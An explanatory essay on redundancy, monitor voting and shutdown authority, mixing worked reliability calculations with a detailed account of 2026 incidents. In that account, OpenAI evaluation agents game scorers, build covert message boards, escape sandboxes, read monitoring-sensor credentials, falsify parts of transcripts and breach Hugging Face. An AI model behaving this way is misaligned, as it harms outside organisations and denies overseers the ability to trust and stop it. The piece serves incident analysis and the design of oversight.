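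The programming workstation didn't control the process, but it could change the rules for stopping it. To keep that authority separate, the plant needs a second set of controllers, and it also has to isolate the workstation from its other networks and check the controllers for unexpected changes. The controllers at the Saudi plant had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. If the switch had been set to block new programs, the attackers would have needed someone at the cabinet to turn the key.

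## Does separation remove single points of failure?

The Saudi plant's separate shutdown controllers still depended on one workstation that could reprogram them all. Adding parts to a system protects it against some faults but also gives it new ways to fail. The following calculations use simple probability and purely illustrative failure rates to compare the two effects.

### Why more spares can make a system worse

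Suppose a system has *n* active units and needs only one of them. Each unit survives the mission with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. When a unit fails, the system handles the failure correctly with probability *c*, called the coverage. If it mishandles even one failure, for example by continuing to use the faulty unit's data, the whole system fails.

Each unit therefore survives (probability *p*), fails and is handled correctly (*qc*), or fails and brings down the system (*q*(1 − *c*)). The probability that no failure is mishandled is (*p* + *qc*)^*n*. This includes the case where every unit has failed and the system has handled every failure correctly but has no unit left to do the work. Subtracting that case gives the reliability:

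R = (*p* + *qc*)^*n* − (*qc*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.99, the system fails this many times in 10,000 missions:

| Units | A mishandled failure | No units left | Total | Total with perfect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 99.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.0001 | 4.00 | 0.0001 |

Adding a second unit greatly improves reliability. Adding a third almost eliminates the risk of running out of units, but it also adds another failure that the system might mishandle, so the total risk of system failure rises slightly. At this failure rate, a third unit helps only if coverage exceeds about 99.03%.

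If coverage is low, adding even a second unit can reduce reliability. For two units, the formula simplifies to *p*² + 2*pqc*. This is greater than *p*, the reliability of one unit, only if *p* + 2*qc* > 1. Since *p* = 1 − *q*, that means 2*qc* > *q*, or *c* > 0.5. With a coverage of 0.4, a pair fails in about 1.2% of missions, compared with 1% for a single unit.

STAR's designers knew of this dependence. Avizienis and colleagues credit Bouricius, Carter and Schneider with formalising it as "coverage" in 1969. Coverage depends on the type of fault and on what else happens during recovery, so treating it as one fixed number is a simplification. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) therefore models permanent, intermittent and transient errors separately and includes events that interfere with recovery. Good data for such models are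 scarce. According to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), researchers usually evaluate fault tolerance for cloud services using simple failure models or records from a single system.

### Three jobs in series

Coverage is the product of the probabilities that the system detects the error, that it then identifies the right unit, and that the recovery then works. If these are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, coverage is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941. Although each step succeeds at least 97% of the time, a pair of units then fails with probability 0.00127, almost 13 times the 0.0001 it would have with perfect coverage.

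Improving the weakest job helps most. Perfect detection would reduce the pair's failure probability only to 0.00108, while perfect recovery would reduce it to 0.00069.

A single program that does all three jobs goes through the same three steps, so separating them doesn't create the problem, but it does add links between the steps. If detection reports to diagnosis over one link and diagnosis sends orders to recovery over another, and each link works 99.5% of the time, coverage falls to 0.932 and the pair's failure probability rises to 0.00145.

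Because the three jobs run in series, a failure in any one can prevent recovery unless that job has a backup. A watchdog timer can catch a hang that the main checks miss. If diagnosis doesn't identify the faulty machine, the system can replace the whole group, as ByteRobust does. If a server doesn't respond to a shutdown command, a power switch can turn it off. Suppose each job has a backup that works in 90% of the cases where the first method fails. The jobs' success probabilities become 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, coverage rises to 0.994, and the pair fails with probability 0.00022. This is a much larger gain than perfecting any one job, but only if the backups don't fail for the same reasons as the first methods.

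### How many monitors must agree?

The same trade-off applies to monitors that can stop a machine. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous runs and stops 1% of safe ones, and the monitors err independently. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Rule for stopping | Miss rate | False-trip rate | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
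| One monitor | 10% | 1% | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 0.1 | 19.7 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.28 | 0.3 |

If each monitor independently misses a danger with probability 0.1, an either-of-two rule misses it with probability 0.1² = 0.01 and a both-of-two rule with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A two-of-three rule misses it when exactly two monitors do or all three do, with probability (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028.

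Two of three is the only arrangement in the table that both misses fewer dangers and causes fewer false trips than a single monitor. Either-of-two misses even fewer dangers, but stops about 19 more safe runs in every 1,000. It is the better choice if a missed danger does more harm than about 108 false trips, which might well be true in a chemical plant but usually wouldn't be in a web shop.

The designer must also decide how the voter handles a silent monitor. If silence counts as "no danger", both remaining monitors must vote to stop, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%. If silence counts as a vote to stop, either remaining monitor can trigger a stop, so the miss rate falls to 1% but false trips become far more common.

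### When monitors miss the same faults

Suppose each monitor still misses 10% of dangerous runs, but 10% of those misses have a cause that affects the other monitors too, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the specification. Then all monitors miss together in 1% of dangerous runs, and each misses another 9% independently. With either-of-two, the miss rate is now about 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.8%, nearly double the 1% calculated for independent monitors.

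Adding monitors helps little. A third monitor that can also stop the machine by itself reduces the miss rate to about 1.07%, compared with 0.1% if the monitors failed independently. A hundred such monitors would still miss 1%. If half of the misses had a shared cause, two monitors would together miss about 5.3%, just over half as many as one monitor.

Shared causes matter more as the monitors improve. If two monitors each miss one danger in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same danger about one time in a million. If 10% of their misses have a shared cause, both will miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. So once monitors are good, removing a shared sensor is likely to help more than improving each monitor.

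False trips can also have shared causes. For example, a power dip can make every monitor raise an alarm, and failed health checks removed healthy servers during the AWS outage. If 10% of false trips have a shared cause, the both-of-two rule stops about 0.11% of safe runs, compared with 0.01% if none do.

### Monitors that fail while waiting

Years may pass before the fault a monitor is meant to catch occurs. If the monitor breaks in the meantime, nobody may notice, because a working monitor also gives no alarm when there is no fault. The switch at Buncefield was inoperable, and nobody had noticed.

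Periodic testing limits how long such a fault stays hidden. If a monitor fails at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the monitor is out of action about λ*T*/2 of the time. This approximation is accurate when λ*T* is small. For longer intervals, the average fraction is 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*). The table is for a monitor that fails once in ten years on average and misses 10% of dangers even when it works.

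| Testing | Average time out of action | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Every year | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| Never, over ten years | 36.8% | 43.1% |

Testing a monitor more often can reduce protection. If each test disables the monitor for two hours while the plant keeps running, monthly testing leaves the plant unprotected about 0.7% of the time, counting both hidden failures and the tests themselves. Weekly testing raises this to 1.3%. Unprotected time is lowest when tests are about 25 days apart.

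The test also has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the shutdown. Suppose a monthly test finds only 80% of failures because it checks the monitor's electronics but never operates the valve. The other 20% stay hidden until the protection is needed. Over ten years, the protection is out of action nearly 10% of the time on average, much more than it would be with a complete test once a year.

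If engineers test two monitors on the same day each year, the chance that both are broken is highest just before that day, and the plant has no working monitor about 0.3% of the time. Testing them six months apart reduces this to about 0.2%. It also gives a technician less opportunity to make the same mistake on both in one visit.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, a form of design diversity, a voter compares the outputs of several programs written from one specification. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the technique's value depends on how independent the failures caused by design faults are across versions.

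By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Some supporters of this approach expected voting to make up for lower quality in each version. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every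 program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

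About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, although the students had worked separately. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The same mistake can cause many shared failures or hardly any, depending on the rest of the program. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Two other programs used an angle to test whether three points lay on a straight line, and both programmers forgot one of the two angles that indicate a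 line. One program failed 231 times because of this and the other 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment. They acknowledged that they had tested one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that the result might not extend to others. The experiment showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, but it didn't show that the method never works. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

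Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the reliability the most critical systems require. At one failure per billion hours, a single test system would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

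In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test programs. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

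Most of the faults were in conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer.

Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming is useful with coding agents.

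Voting cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, but one program accounts for much of that improvement. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures by single programs. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, much closer to the 131 for groups. Voting works well against an outlier like this, but it did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about 0.3 times on average, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

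The test used only one specification and one program from each combination, so other tasks could give different results. But changing the language model, coding tool or programming language doesn't by itself make mistakes independent.

### Outages in services built with redundancy

Large internet services keep spare servers, power supplies and even whole data centres. To find out why these services still go down, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 1,247 news articles and company reports on 597 unplanned outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015. Twenty-five of the services averaged less than 99.9% uptime, or more than about nine hours of downtime a year.

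They concluded that redundancy alone is not enough to avoid single points of failure, because detection, failover and the backups all have to work. Their examples include failures at each step.

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Detection | A service monitored spikes in read and write requests but not in login requests, and a spike in logins overloaded it |
| Failover | The main power failed, and the equipment that should have brought in the backup generators couldn't synchronise them |
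| Backup | The main and spare network devices had the same memory bug |
| Return to service | Millions of waiting users reconnected at once, and the service went down again |

The monitoring software had bugs too. In one outage, a bug kept it from detecting a memory leak. In another, the failover successfully moved traffic to a second data centre, but the caches there were still empty, so the extra requests overloaded its database.

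Upgrades were the most common known cause, with 54 outages, followed by network problems with 52 and software bugs with 51. This ranking is uncertain because the cause of 355 of the 597 outages was unknown. An upgrade can defeat redundancy because engineers often install the same new version on every copy.

Gunawi and colleagues didn't count how many outages came from each step. Their study also can't show how often recovery works, because successful recoveries rarely make the news. A service might handle 999 server failures and appear in the data only because of the thousandth. The data therefore show how redundancy fails but don't give a value for coverage.

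### Errors that software detected and then mishandled

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, looked more closely at what happens after detection. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used data storage and processing systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data. Such failures should have been rare, since the systems were designed to survive the loss of a machine.

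In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had signalled a non-fatal error and other code had then handled it incorrectly. The developers had checked for the error in all but one case, so detection worked and the failure came from the response. Only 25% of the non-catastrophic failures involved incorrect error handling.

Many of the mistakes were simple.

| Mistake in the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
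|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| It shut down the whole cluster for too broad a range of errors | 8% |
| It contained a "to do" note instead of a complete response | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that running the code once would have revealed | 23% |
| It had a more complex bug | 34% |

The HBase database lost data while splitting a large table. It had already removed the old table's entry when an error stopped it from creating the new entries, and the error-handling code only wrote a message to the log. The fix was to retry the split. Another system did not respond to a rare restart, which disrupted a cluster of 4,000 machines.

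Another HBase failure came from acting on a false suspicion. The master server lost contact with a storage server, treated it as dead, and began moving its data to another machine. The storage server then came back and accepted new data from users. The master had already copied the old records, so the new data was lost when the other machine took over. Fencing the storage server before moving its data would have prevented the loss.

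These results are a reason to test recovery code before adding more of it. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also built a tool that searches programs for the simplest mistakes and found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. The tool would have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures if developers had used it and fixed what it found.

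The sample excluded the many errors that the software handled correctly, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that error handling usually fails. The reports came from databases meant for software bugs, so configuration mistakes were probably underrepresented. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures.

### When is a separate monitor worth adding?

A separate monitor is most useful against faults that would disable a built-in check. Suppose a built-in check detects 95% of faults while it is running, and its recovery commands always work. A separate monitor also detects 95% when running, but it is out of action 2% of the time and its recovery commands fail 3% of the time. It therefore handles 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 90.3%, of faults, compared with 95% for the built-in check while that check is running.

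| Faults that also stop the built-in check | Built-in check | Separate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1% handled | 90.3% handled |
| 5% | 90.3% handled | 90.3% handled |
| 10% | 85.5% handled | 90.3% handled |

There is roughly a 5% chance that the separate monitor or its order fails, so the separate monitor is better if more than about 5% of faults stop the built-in check. Separation is therefore likely to help where hangs and power losses are common. If most faults are bad inputs that leave the program running, a few checks in the program may work better.

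Using a built-in check and a separate one together can be better than using either alone. If 10% of faults stop the built-in check, the two together handle about 94.5% of faults, even if they miss the same faults while running. But either can order a recovery, so the design needs a rule for conflicting orders and has to tolerate false trips from both.

The calculation assumes that the separate monitor receives reliable data and that its commands take effect. If the monitor shares a sensor with the system it checks, or if a fault also cuts the monitor's connection to the power switch, the monitor may handle far fewer than 90.3% of faults.

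Some element still has to give or carry out the final order. Separation helps most when that element is simple enough to test thoroughly and its own failure leaves the system in a safe state. The electromagnets that hold a reactor's control rods meet both conditions, as long as cooling continues. A rocket in flight, such as Ariane 501, has no comparable safe state.

A combined design has fewer links, fewer versions to keep compatible and less recovery code to test. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even reduce the reliability of hardware, because it adds components that can fail. In a group of 50 identical web servers, each may need only a program that exits on a serious internal error and a simple supervisor that restarts it. The other 49 servers continue to serve customers during a restart, so an unnecessary one does little harm. A separate diagnosis service would add another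 program to maintain, and a bug in it could restart all 50.

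## What AI incidents in 2026 show about detection, diagnosis and stopping

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, and outside researchers examined what the agents had done. The record is detailed enough to ask who noticed the problem, who worked out its cause, who could stop the agents and who approved a restart.

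The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared service meant only to supply them with software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

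Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they could produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

### Three warnings and a restart

OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, describes three warnings before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The report describes no response to either finding.

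On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, and kept using it for another week.

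Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and took it down. This time the responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy with the known weaknesses blocked. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

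Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

In fault-tolerance terms, the responders removed the error (the damage to the service) and one fault (the weaknesses in the service), but left another fault in place, which was the agents' tendency to look for such weaknesses. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the main model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and that both became more common during training. Some of the agents that built the second message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was available.

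A restart is a useful test of a repair only if someone checks whether the error returns. The agents were back online within a day of the restart, and OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July.

Information was also lost between the people who made the diagnosis and those with the authority to act on it. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Failure to act fits 27 June better than missed warnings, because the monitor worked and the responders found the right evaluation two weeks before the breach.

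OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July. It plans to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

### Two companies, each with half the evidence

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a system that uses language models to separate real security alerts from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so detection probably took about two days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

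Hugging Face closed the paths the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing whose agents they were. It correctly concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model the system used. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Its investigators used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Without it, other companies' safeguards would have delayed the diagnosis.

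Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't stop them at their source. OpenAI could stop them there but didn't know it needed to. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

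Neither company could easily have made this diagnosis from its own evidence alone. If Hugging Face had recognised the address earlier, it might have alerted OpenAI before OpenAI's own monitor did, but neither company says when Hugging Face found it.

The clearest evidence had been available since 8 July in the agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought). When one agent discovered the message board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it said in a post that August that it had concentrated them on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that could detect network scans and unusual requests but not the agents' plans.

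### From the alert to a complete stop

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first order to stop the evaluation.

| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
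| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI does not describe the sensor credentials being used. Still, agents that can obtain a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, even if it runs on separate hardware. The attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant had a similar advantage once they reached the workstation that programmed the shutdown controllers.

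Stopping everything took much longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, shut down the container service it used for training. By 23 July staff reported that all work with the family of research models had ended. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after the attribution, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had only just identified.

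OpenAI had the authority to stop its own models, but it seems to have lacked a complete list of what to stop. STAR's repair processor had a power switch for each of a fixed set of units, whereas a research company may have many versions of a model running for different teams. OpenAI says it is developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task.

OpenAI has also changed the rule for responders. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

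On 19 July this rule would have required a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets. It would also have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. A mistaken pause would have wasted some evaluation time, which is far less harmful than a breach of another company. However, the total time lost depends on how often the monitors raise false alarms, and OpenAI doesn't report a rate.

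OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly. But OpenAI improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in a different one. An earlier alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, since the June alert came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it.

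### What outsiders could check

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

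The researchers concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, and they didn't check the claims in its technical report. The independent evidence therefore covers the agents' behaviour much better than the company's response. OpenAI is the only detailed source for the decision of 27 June, the restart of 7 July and the delay on 19 July. Its account is unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible, but an outsider might have asked who else knew about the alerts.

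There was also too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

The two reports are hard to compare on falsified records. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both could be true if the logs stayed intact but showed a different command from the one that ran, which would still mislead a monitor that only read the logs.

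METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A developer that wants to resume training within days would have to wait for the findings or rely on its own diagnosis.

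### Three restarts

The breach led to a longer pause, and a further incident in September led to another.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | What it did before restarting | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations, from 5 July | About two days | Rebuilt the package service and blocked known weaknesses | Agents reached the internet within a day |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after the breach | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and extended monitoring | A research model gained limited internet access in September |
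| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, from September | 11 days | Had AI agents try to escape, then fixed what they found | Training resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the two-week pause in August. OpenAI later explained that some research had continued during the pause. The August post said that many workloads would stay paused until they had moved to environments that met the new security standard, and safety and alignment work moved first. Restarting in stages limits the damage if the diagnosis is wrong, provided that the first workloads are low-risk.

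In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which puts the start at 20 September.

This time OpenAI tested its repairs before the restart. Teams of its own agents tried to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configurations that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. This was a better procedure than in July, when OpenAI discovered the gaps in its repair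 only after the evaluations resumed, if at all.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. For the easy routes, safety depends on responders acting on an alert, the step that failed in June.

It is also unclear who had to approve the restart. The Tribune and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attribute the decision to OpenAI and name no person or committee. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported that a separate pilot review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds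 of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called that standard an aspiration, so a safety case is very unlikely to have been a strict condition for a restart three days later.

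OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That wording doesn't specify whose refusal would keep a model switched off.

In an earlier case, OpenAI paused a model designed for long tasks and restored access after adding monitoring of sequences of actions. Previous models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but OpenAI reported that this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A monitor that judges each action separately could miss a series of attempts that each look harmless. Unlike the July repair of the package service, the new monitoring addressed the behaviour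 that had caused the pause.

### Incidents found late, and incidents never published

Other cases also came to light slowly. An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. This became known in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access. On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

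Since July, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The few incidents with a detailed timeline are therefore a small part of the total and may not be typical. Most of them come from OpenAI, which could mean it had more incidents, looked harder for them or published more about them.

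The published cases, like the news reports of cloud outages, can't show how often protection works, because a developer can choose not to report an agent it stopped inside the sandbox. The delays of days and weeks described here come from cases in which early detection or the response to it had already failed.

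## Dividing monitoring and shutdown roles for AI agents

A company that uses an AI agent also has to detect problems, find their causes and stop the agent when necessary. Monitors detect problems by checking each action the agent requests, such as a payment or a file deletion, or by reading its outputs and written reasoning. An incident team or a separate diagnostic system looks for the cause. Whoever controls the agent's credentials, network access or computing power has the authority to stop it.

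Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers sends €9,000 to an unknown bank account. The cause could be a bug, misuse, an intrusion or the model's own behaviour.

| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | A software update mixed up two suppliers' bank details | The supplier database contains the wrong account | Correct the database and the update |
| Misuse | An employee told the agent to pay his own company | The instruction is in the log | Remove the employee's access |
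| Intrusion | An invoice contained hidden text with a new account number | The agent pays correctly when the text is removed | Confirm every change of account with the supplier |
| The model's own behaviour | The agent invented an account number to finish its task | The number appears in nothing the agent read | Restrict or replace the model |

Restarting the agent would fix none of these four faults. But the first step for all of them is to block further payments, so the company can do that without waiting for a diagnosis.

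Diagnosis is harder when several agents share the work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three difficulties. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may not be obvious even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. If agents share an account, the log may not show on whose behalf they acted.

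Different ways of stopping an agent also have different effects. Revoking the payment credential stops new payments, but the agent can still send emails. Cutting its network access stops both and preserves its memory for investigators. Switching off its computer may destroy that evidence, and it doesn't cancel payments the bank has already scheduled or stop other agents this one has started elsewhere.

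### An agent with payment access

Agents don't always obey a rule to get the user's confirmation before acting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's approval. A safer design would keep the bank password away from the agent.

In this example, a small program called the payment gateway holds the password on a separate machine. Before each payment, it checks a stop register, on a third machine, for a stop order. It does not pay if it finds an order or gets no response. Two monitors and anyone on the incident team can enter an order. One monitor applies fixed rules about amounts and recipients, and the other is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning. The incident team can also phone the bank and have it block the account.

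| What fails | What happens | Can the company still stop payments? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores an instruction to stop | The gateway refuses its requests | Yes |
| The rule-based monitor crashes | The other monitor and the incident team can still enter an order | Yes |
| Both monitors miss a bad payment | Nobody enters an order | Yes, but nobody has a reason to |
| The incident team can't find the cause | The stop remains in force during the investigation | Yes |
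| The stop register crashes | The gateway gets no answer and refuses every payment | Payments have already stopped |
| The stop register loses an order | The gateway keeps paying | Only through the bank |
| The gateway pays without checking | Stop orders have no effect | Only through the bank |

The stop still works if the agent, either monitor or the incident team fails. It depends on the register and the gateway, where the dangerous failures are those that let payments through. The bank provides a backup for both, as long as one stolen administrator password can't unlock all three. The company could test the whole path every month by entering a stop order and then trying to send one euro to another of its own accounts.

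The third row shows a different problem, in which the switch works but nobody knows to press it. A daily limit at the bank would help because it caps the loss even when every monitor misses the fault.

### Three designs from 2026

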